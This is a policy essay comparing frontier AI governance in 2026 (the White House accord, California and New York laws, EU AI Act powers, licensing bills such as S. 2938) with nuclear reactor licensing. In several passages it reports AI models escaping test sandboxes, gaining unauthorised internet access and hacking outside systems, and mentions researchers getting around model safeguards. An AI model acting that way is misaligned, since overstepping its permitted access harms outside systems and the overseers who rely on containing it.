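The government has found other ways to hurt a developer. The essay *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that on June 12 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a license to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on June 30, after 18 days.

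This was an export license with a doubtful legal basis. When a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so it is unclear whether anyone has exported anything. An Anthropic customer sued over the order on June 23. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, which reportedly began when Amazon researchers found a way around the models' safeguards.

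A developer can therefore lose a product overnight, as a utility can lose the use of a reactor under an immediately effective order. But the NRC must give its reasons and offer a hearing. Other developers could learn little from Lutnick's letter about how to avoid a similar one, which weakens it as a deterrent.

### The accord of September 29

Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Most coverage calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

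The signers agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
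2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it imposes no legal duty, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. The signers did write that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company might take that as a warning to behave well, but the warning was weak because Trump had promised earlier that day that the government wouldn't limit AI development.

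The signers and the White House disagreed on how much the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised, or had promised it before.

In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. INPO's members also help write its standards, but the same standards apply to every plant. Under the accord, two companies could hire different auditors to answer different questions, and both could truthfully report that they had passed.

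The accord also lacks the pressure from peers and insurers that INPO's admirers credit for INPO's success. An AI auditor reports its findings to the company's own board. If the board does nothing, the accord gives rival companies no way to find out.

### The promised board and the auditors

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he instead announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists as members the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The members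 report to Trump and his chief of staff.

The task force's job is to coordinate federal policy on AI, not to check whether six companies keep their commitments. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects it to issue voluntary guidance and let the industry lead on safety. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he says it will also assess whether the government needs enforcement powers. Developers may doubt that the task force is impartial because Emil Michael, its Pentagon official, had called Amodei "a liar" on social media during a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models.

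OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which could stop companies from choosing lenient ones. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The companies first wanted federal oversight of the body, but dropped the idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

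The three companies based their plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but without federal oversight the plan lacks the most important part of that model. Under the Securities Exchange Act, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to such a body, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading for the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions. A company expelled from the AI body could still train and sell models. Every owner of an American reactor belongs to INPO, but Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which signed the accord, were not among the three companies behind the plan.

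Outside auditing has made some progress at OpenAI. On November 16 the company announced a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements that resemble an INPO visit. The assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises, talk to its staff and must disclose conflicts of interest. The pilot also has procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. Publication would improve on INPO's secrecy, but OpenAI chose the assessors and designed the pilot itself.

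AI companies continue to make voluntary promises. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signers of the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### Why the companies might manage it

AI companies know far more about their models than any government does. A nuclear inspector can look up how a cooling pump should behave, but no such reference exists for a newly trained model, and often only its developer has had the chance to test it. Simpson and colleagues argue that voluntary initiatives can draw on this expertise, as INPO does with its borrowed staff, without overburdening the companies.

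AI companies can also move faster than legislators. New York's governor signed the state's main law on frontier AI in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. In that time, a developer can train and release several models and discover risks that no legislator had thought of.

Another argument is that a regulator might serve politicians instead of the public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, wrote shortly before the accord that developers already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, but not a regulator under White House control (Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). This worry is easy to understand because the June order came three months after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for wanting limits on the use of its models. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute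 also considers the accord a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

The best evidence for self-regulation is that OpenAI has paused some of its own work. On August 18 it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the company tests models, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios reported that the pause would last two weeks and cover some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model,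 might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety rules.

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause, the company also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

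OpenAI stopped twice in six weeks, although no regulator ordered it to and it had no license to lose. Philadelphia Electric, which could have lost its license, had years of warnings about Peach Bottom and never closed the plant to deal with them.

OpenAI has also proposed stricter rules for itself. On September 28 it wrote that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares the ideal document to the safety arguments that aviation and nuclear companies write, though it acknowledges that an equally rigorous one is hard to write for AI. A utility that wanted to build a reactor had to write a similar document, but the regulator decided whether it was good enough.

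The pauses are weaker evidence than they look, because OpenAI acted only after its models had escaped. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, whereas Peach Bottom's owner had to convince the NRC. Even an honest company can too easily convince itself that resuming is safe if it answers to no one else, especially if its competitors keep working during the pause.

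Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have recognized that last difficulty. In September he told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, but that agreement could be hard to reach (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

### Bhardwaj's argument from nuclear power

Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar, thinks the nuclear industry offers AI companies a blueprint. In an October 2026 opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he argues that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another". He points out that they have already lost control of models, including one that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and warns that the next incident might shut down an electricity grid or a water system, or cause a wave of wrong diagnoses.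 He considers government regulation essential, but thinks the more immediate question is whether the companies can act before they lose their credibility and face legal consequences.

The companies do have a shared reputation to protect. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. People this uneasy may blame the whole industry if one company's model causes a disaster. A careful developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals inspected, as Rees argued that careful utilities did.

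But the AI companies Bhardwaj describes face much more pressure to copy a reckless competitor than Rees's utilities did. Bhardwaj worries that if one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, and that if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take that as permission to do the same. A utility that skipped its pump tests might save some money, but it didn't win customers from the utility in the next state. An AI company that skips a month of testing may release its model first and take customers from everyone else. Rivals that fear an accident then have a reason to stop it, but they also have a reason to copy it so that they don't fall behind.

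AI developers so far have no good way to hold one another to safe practices. No law makes one developer pay for another's accident, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor owners, and no insurer requires membership in an industry body. The developers could create some of this pressure by contract, for instance by agreeing to let an INPO-style team inspect their offices and to have the grades read out at an annual dinner. This might work, but the utilities that joined INPO already ran their plants under federal licenses, so their success doesn't show that an unlicensed industry could do the same.

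### The Atlantic Council's reply

Three days after the signing, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) that the accord would work only with binding enforcement or federal oversight. This position does not reject self-regulation, and it is close to the view that INPO works because reactors can lose their operating licenses.

Suppose an auditor tells a developer that its sandbox leaks and that fixing it would delay the next model by six weeks. The chief executive thinks the auditor is exaggerating, and a rival is about to release a better model. Under the accord, the board committee should insist on the repair. If the committee sides with the chief executive, the auditor can resign or complain, but nobody can make the company wait. INPO was in a similar position at Peach Bottom in 1986, except that the NRC could eventually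 intervene.

Defenders of the accord could answer that it is only two months old and that laws may follow if it fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* argues that voluntary commitments were never meant to be permanent, and warns that treating them as permanent could lead to a decade of promises with nobody accountable for breaking them. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would give officials more power over frontier models. Until one passes, a developer that breaks its promises has to worry mainly about two states and the European Union.

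### Fines in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most strictly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation of these rules, including when a company makes a false statement about its risks or fails to follow its own framework.

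This gives the companies' own rules some legal force, which the accord does not. But each company writes its own framework and can change a rule that becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. From January 2027, large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

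The fines are about as large as the NRC's 1988 fine over Peach Bottom, but they should affect a big AI company less than that fine affected a utility. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which is 30,000 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. A company that cared only about money would not delay a major release for a day to avoid a fine of that size. Publicity might hurt it more than the fine, and a single failure could involve many violations. Still, the nuclear record gives little reason to expect penalties of this size to do much on their own.

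### Europe's power to remove a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

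The EU's AI Act lets the Commission escalate enforcement in steps, as the NRC can. The Commission can demand documents and then get access to the model to test it. If its tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also make a company's promises binding. Where necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

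For a large company, losing access to the European market could be worse than the fine. A developer with worldwide sales of €40 billion a year, a quarter of them in Europe, would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If it could not sell in Europe, it would lose about €27 million in sales a day, and the lost sales would exceed the fine after about six weeks.

A long withdrawal from the market would therefore resemble the suspension of a license in some ways. It would stop a particular product from earning money until the developer satisfied an official, and the Commission could order it before a disaster occurred. The threat of either sanction also gives companies a reason to comply with milder measures.

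But the developer starts from a stronger position than a reactor owner. It needed no permission to release the model, so the Commission has to build a case against it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also share its preliminary findings and hear the company's side. A developer that resisted could probably keep selling in the meantime, which a reactor owner can't do under an immediately effective order.

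The Commission's power also applies only within Europe. A developer could obey a withdrawal order and keep selling the same model in the United States and Asia. Peach Bottom's owner, by contrast, could not move its reactors to another country. Some developers might leave the European market rather than comply, though few would readily give up a quarter of their sales.

The Commission may soon use these powers on two American companies. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*.

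The companies may have a good defense. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the escapes. An NRC license covers a reactor from the time its owner loads fuel, before the plant sells any power. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can keep a dangerous model away from European customers but can do little about one that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

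## The view that frontier AI developers should need a license

Supporters of licensing want frontier AI developers to need government permission to release a model, and perhaps to train one. A public body would attach conditions to the license and could revoke it if the developer broke them. If an auditor warned a licensed developer that its sandbox was not secure, the chief executive would have to weigh the cost of fixing it against the risk of losing the right to sell the model.

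The best-known American proposals date from 2023. The two senators behind the main one have since turned to a bill that would require developers to submit to federal testing but not to hold a license.

### Altman's answer to the Senate

On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked how the government should keep control of AI. Altman said he would create an agency to license AI work above some level of capability, and the agency should be able to "take that license away", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. PBS (2023) reported that the agency could be American or global.

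In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was less definite. He suggested that the government "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Under registration alone, a developer would tell the government about its model but not have to wait for approval. Altman also wanted developers to test models before release, with outside help, and to publish the results. He thought a broad group of experts should keep the safety rules up to date.

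He did not explain where the threshold should be. The NRC does not have this problem, because nobody disputes whether a machine is a nuclear reactor. An AI regulator would have to decide which models are capable enough to need a license, possibly before their training is finished.

The law firm Pillsbury names Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among those who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Altman's support was notable because he was asking Congress to regulate his own company, although a license might also have made it harder for smaller rivals to catch up with OpenAI.

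By May 2025 he no longer emphasized licensing. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 proposal with his testimony that month, in which he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". A license that meets this condition would be hard to design, since a regulator would have to be able to delay a model it had doubts about.

### Permission before the harm

Anderljung and colleagues set out a fuller argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). A licensing regime makes a company show that it meets safety standards before it does something dangerous, while ordinary enforcement punishes the company after it has broken a rule. Governments already license airlines, power generators, drugmakers and banks.

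The argument for licensing is strongest for harm that nobody can undo. A fine may persuade a company to be more careful next time, but it doesn't help the victims of a weapon built with a model's help. If the developer has published the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, no regulator can recover the copies. *Paper launch*, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a co-author's institute, predicted that industry self-regulation would "increasingly be insufficient".

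Anderljung and colleagues described two possible licenses. A developer would need a deployment license to release a new frontier model widely, much as a drugmaker needs approval to sell a new drug. A development license would apply earlier and might require the developer to protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess risks before starting a new training run. Pilots of experimental aircraft and laboratories that handle dangerous germs already need this kind of early approval.

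A utility likewise needed one permission to build a reactor and another to run it. But the first permission matters more for AI, because a model can cause harm before its release if someone steals it or the developer uses it internally for months. The unreleased OpenAI model that escaped from its sandbox in 2026 would not have needed a deployment license. A development license could have covered it, though a regulator might also have missed the weakness in the sandbox.

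Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They thought it might be too burdensome for the models of 2023. The case for licensing is stronger now that AI agents have broken out of test environments and hacked outside systems, although none of these incidents has yet caused harm on the scale Anderljung and colleagues had in mind.

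Anderljung and colleagues also set a higher threshold for revoking a license than section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, under which any violation is grounds for revocation. They discussed denying a company access to the market for "particularly egregious instances of non-compliance and harm". Their example was a company that repeatedly released models that helped cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage, while ignoring explicit instructions from the regulator. By that standard, Peach Bottom would probably have kept running in 1987, since its sleeping operators had not hurt anyone. Elsewhere, though, the paper describes a deployment license that a developer keeps only while it can demonstrate compliance, which is closer to the NRC's approach.

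The paper did not settle who could run such a regime. If the regulator had too few experts, it would depend on the companies for information and might end up serving their interests. The paper suggested making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry and having outside experts check the regulator's work.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, led the subcommittee that had questioned Altman. On September 8, 2023, they announced an outline for a law whose first item was a licensing regime. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

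AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the one-page outline as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The outline covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, and companies that develop models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. A small firm that sold face-recognition software to the police might have needed a license alongside OpenAI. Many models that anyone can download in 2026 are more capable than GPT-4, so Congress would have to choose a threshold that it could raise.

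These companies would register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs:

- risk management
- testing before release
- data governance, meaning control over the data it uses
- reporting of adverse incidents

The testing condition requires a developer to have a testing program, but the outline sets no result that a model must achieve. A company could discover that its model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, release the model anyway, and still meet the condition. Before licensing a reactor, by contrast, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the plant will be safe enough. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed to this gap when it wrote that licensing AI firms first requires definitions of safety, responsibility and harm.

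The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, this covers applicants but not companies that already have a license, though the senators almost certainly didn't mean to exempt them. The NRC keeps inspecting plants after it licenses them.

Incident reports would be more public than INPO's. The outline calls for a public database where consumers and researchers could learn about significant failures. Outsiders would not have to rely on leaks or company announcements. But developers might report less if each report could embarrass them, and INPO keeps its evaluations secret for a similar reason.

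The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules to stop the industry from capturing its regulator. These rules would need some care, because a strict ban on recent industry employees might have excluded Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, who had recently worked for a utility and for INPO. An AI regulator would have even fewer places to find experienced staff, since so much of the expertise is inside a handful of companies.

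Anna Lenhart, who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the framework but doubted that one body could know enough about every use of AI, from self-driving cars to housing. "That's where I get a bit stuck on the licensing regime idea," she said in WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). Her doubt applies more to the high-risk uses than to frontier models, because a body that licensed only a few frontier developers could work with a much narrower range of expertise.

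The outline included sanctions besides the license. State attorneys general might share the power to enforce the rules, and people harmed by a model could sue its developer. A state official might therefore have more influence over an AI company than over a reactor. In the Pilgrim case, the Massachusetts attorney general could not even get a hearing to ask for stricter measures.

Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee held a hearing on the framework. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it a "strong and positive" step, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that audits and certifications were half-measures that could give lawmakers "the illusion that we've done enough". He wanted them to ask whether some AI systems should exist. A licensing body could answer that question by refusing a license,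 but only if the law let it refuse a company whose programs met every requirement.

### How the framework compares with a reactor license

The framework does not mention suspending or revoking a license. Since a license would depend on the four programs, a developer that abandoned one could presumably lose its license. But Congress would still have had to decide who could withdraw it and how.

| | Reactor license | 2023 framework |
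|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Running a particular reactor | Developing general-purpose or high-risk models; unclear whether each new model needs its own license |
| Who decides | The NRC | A new independent oversight body |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A material false statement, any violation, or facts that would have justified refusal | None listed |
| Emergency orders | Can take effect before a hearing | Not mentioned |
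| Hearing | The company can demand one, and others whom the order affects can request one | Not mentioned |
| Restart | The NRC can require its approval first | Not mentioned |

The one-page outline lacks the rules that made the license so expensive to lose at Peach Bottom, where the reactors went offline within days and stayed offline until the NRC was satisfied. It would be unfair to expect the outline to match a law that Congress and the NRC have refined for seventy years, and Blumenthal told the September hearing that neither senator had "pride of ownership" over the text.

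Suppose a licensed developer called Northgate releases a model in June. In August an employee tells the oversight body that managers faked some of the safety tests, and a hospital reports that the model has broken into its network. If the body had the NRC's powers, it could order Northgate to switch the model off immediately, before any hearing.

It is unclear under the framework whether the body could act that night or would have to go to court first, and what Northgate would lose. The NRC's 1987 order stopped the reactors at Peach Bottom but not the same company's plant at Limerick. If an AI license belonged to the company, suspending it might shut down every model Northgate sells, including older ones that hospitals and banks rely on. Officials would hesitate to do that, and Northgate would know it. Separate licenses for each model would make a suspension easier to use but would add paperwork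 to every release.

Restart would be harder to settle than the other questions. A utility can test its pumps and valves against known specifications, so the NRC can list what the utility must do to reopen. No one has an equally reliable list for an AI model. Northgate could properly run the tests that were faked and repair the fault that let the model into the hospital, but the same training might have given the model other dangerous behaviors that no test covers. The regulator would have to accept some uncertainty or keep the model off the market indefinitely.

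### A testing program first

The detailed bill took two years instead of four months, and it would not create a license. Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. The bill would set up a Department of Energy program to test advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

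Developers would have to take part, and would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights if the energy secretary asked. The Department would then look for signs that the model might escape human control, deceive its operators, help a foreign enemy build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. Its testers would try to break the model's safeguards at least as skillfully as real attackers could, and give the developer a formal report on the risks they found.

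A developer that did not take part, or withheld what the secretary asked for, could not deploy its model. Deploying means giving anyone outside the company access, so the ban would cover free open-weight releases as well as paid services, but not a company's own use of its model.

The bill's text contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before deployment, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on deployment until a model meets them. If Northgate gave the Department everything it asked for and the tests showed that the model could help make a biological weapon, Northgate could still legally release the model the next day, because the bill gives the Department no power to refuse permission.

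Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of its compulsory disclosure and fines, though it would give the Department no direct regulatory power. The article predicts that active regulation will follow. It also notes that the bill provides no new money, which could be a serious problem for a program that must outdo skilled attackers and examine several frontier models a year.

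Supporters see the disclosures as a useful start. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, praises the bill for giving the government information about models before their public release. But it describes the lack of required disclosure before training or internal use as a shortcoming. The bill's definition of a developer includes companies taking steps to start a training run, so the secretary might be able to request information at those stages but could not stop the training.

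The bill also omits the incident reports that the 2023 framework would have required. According to Biometric Update, Stanford professor Daniel Ho argued that testing before release "is not enough" and that the government also needs to learn what goes wrong afterwards. Inspectors can watch a reactor run for decades, whereas the Department might see a new model only before customers have discovered what it can do.

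The 10^26 threshold is simple to apply but may be hard to keep current. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a joint resolution before the change took effect.

A license could come later. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements". The plan could also propose a new agency. If superintelligent AI seemed likely, the Department would have to develop options that might include nationalization.

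If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the rules for developers would apply at once, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The testing program would have to start by April 1 and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The plan would be due by December 27, and Congress would then need to pass another law before any developer held a license that could be revoked.

### What a million dollars a day would do

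Under the bill, a developer that broke either the duty to take part or the bar on deployment would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum.

For a developer with revenue of $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, the minimum fine would be about 1.2 percent of revenue. If a new model raised its revenue by 5 percent, the extra $4.1 million a day would be about four times the fine.

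The NRC's fines are smaller but can take a larger share of revenue. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $960,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. The NRC's maximum fine of $372,240 per violation per day is about 39 percent of that. A fine would have to be about $32 million a day to take the same share of the AI developer's revenue. The NRC can also suspend a reactor's license, which cuts off all of the reactor's revenue.

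On the other hand, S. 2938 requires much less of a developer than the NRC requires of a reactor owner. A company can comply by sharing information and letting the Department test its model, without having to delay the release until the model is safe. A fine of $365 million a year may be enough to make most companies comply, unless they think handing over their weights would expose their most valuable secrets to theft.

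The fine would be too weak to deter a company that valued secrecy more than the money. The bill names no official who could order the model off the market, so the company might pay the fine and keep selling it. A judge could impose a larger fine, but the company would not know in advance how large. A reactor owner can't make the same choice, because running the plant after a license suspension would be a further violation and NRC inspectors work on site.

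### The push for a vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office has drafted a broader AI bill that, like S. 2938, includes an evaluation program, a duty to take part and penalties. This gives the proposal a second route through Congress.

The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave the sponsors of S. 2938 a new argument. In September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked public websites and removed any doubt about the danger. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The letter came two weeks before the White House accord, which relies on industry-led evaluations.

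House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election, and said Congress should not smother American innovation. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. S. 2938 needs 60 votes to overcome a likely filibuster in the Senate, and Trump might veto it given that view. A license would restrict developers more than S. 2938 does, so it would presumably face even stronger resistance.

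### Calls in 2026 to treat AI like nuclear power

The incidents also prompted new comparisons with nuclear power. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted frontier model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

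Redundancy means that if one safeguard fails, another should still work, just as Lakeside had more than one generator for its cooling pumps. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson complained that the industry was not taking safety nearly seriously enough. A careful company could add redundant safeguards without a license. A license would matter if a careless company refused to add them, or if competition made even careful companies cut their planning short. Wanting AI companies to behave like nuclear plants therefore fits well with wanting them to need a license, but a person can hold the first view without the second. Bhardwaj, for instance, takes the nuclear industry mainly as a model for self-regulation.

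Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, came closer to asking for a license. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) named the NRC first among examples of the kind of agency the United States lacked for AI. He wanted a commission, ideally with five members, that could investigate companies, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic or imminent threats, with those orders probably subject to court review. But he wrote only that the commission "might have licensing authority", and added that this was not clear.

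His commission would have some of the powers that the 2023 framework left out, but perhaps not the power to license. It could stop a dangerous model without having approved it beforehand. The developer would not have to prove anything before release, so the commission would have to find the danger before it could act.

Sunstein also saw a legal obstacle to the independent body that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. The Supreme Court had recently rejected most limits on the president's power to fire the heads of agencies, so Congress probably could not make an AI commission fully independent. He suggested that a president might publicly promise not to fire its members without good cause, but nobody could enforce that promise. A president who wanted a favored company's model on the market could replace the officials who had suspended its license, so a developer with friends in the White House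 might have little fear of suspension.

Other groups ask for licenses outright. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a regulator with three tiers of license. A developer would need the first to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, describes a regime that would track and license the hardware for frontier AI as well as the creation of models. These proposals resemble reactor licensing more closely than S. 2938 does because the government could refuse permission before a developer had built anything dangerous. Controls on hardware could also help the government detect unlicensed training of large models, which would otherwise be much easier to hide than a reactor.

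## The view that officials need only a power to stop a model

Some people who want a government backstop for frontier AI prefer stop orders to licenses. Developers could build and release models without asking permission, but officials could issue a stop order to halt the release or use of a dangerous model. Members of Congress proposed several versions of this in 2026. Much of its appeal comes from objections to licensing, though some of those objections also apply to stop orders.

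### Objections to licensing

IBM opposed an AI license in 2023, arguing that it would hurt open development and invite regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it oversees. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, similarly writes in a draft statute that state rules on how developers design, train and release models impede competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities". A large company can more easily afford the lawyers and testers that a license requires.

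Congress could answer the worry about startups by licensing only the biggest developers. Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. A licensing agency deals constantly with the same few companies, and once it has approved a model it may be slow to admit that the model is dangerous. But officials with only the power to stop a model can also play favorites, by stopping one company's model and leaving a rival's alone.

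Another objection to licensing is that no threshold identifies the dangerous models for long. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing was not feasible, partly because it keeps getting cheaper to train a model of any given ability. This is a good argument against a fixed threshold, but stop orders need a threshold too. The main House bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in S. 2938. Officials could raise that number but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

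Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up voluntary security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Opponents of licensing worry most about delay. If an agency took a month to review each of 20 new models and only one was dangerous, it would delay 19 safe models by a month each to catch the dangerous one, while a stop order would hold up only the dangerous one. Supporters of licensing can reply that a stop order may come too late, especially for an open-weight model.

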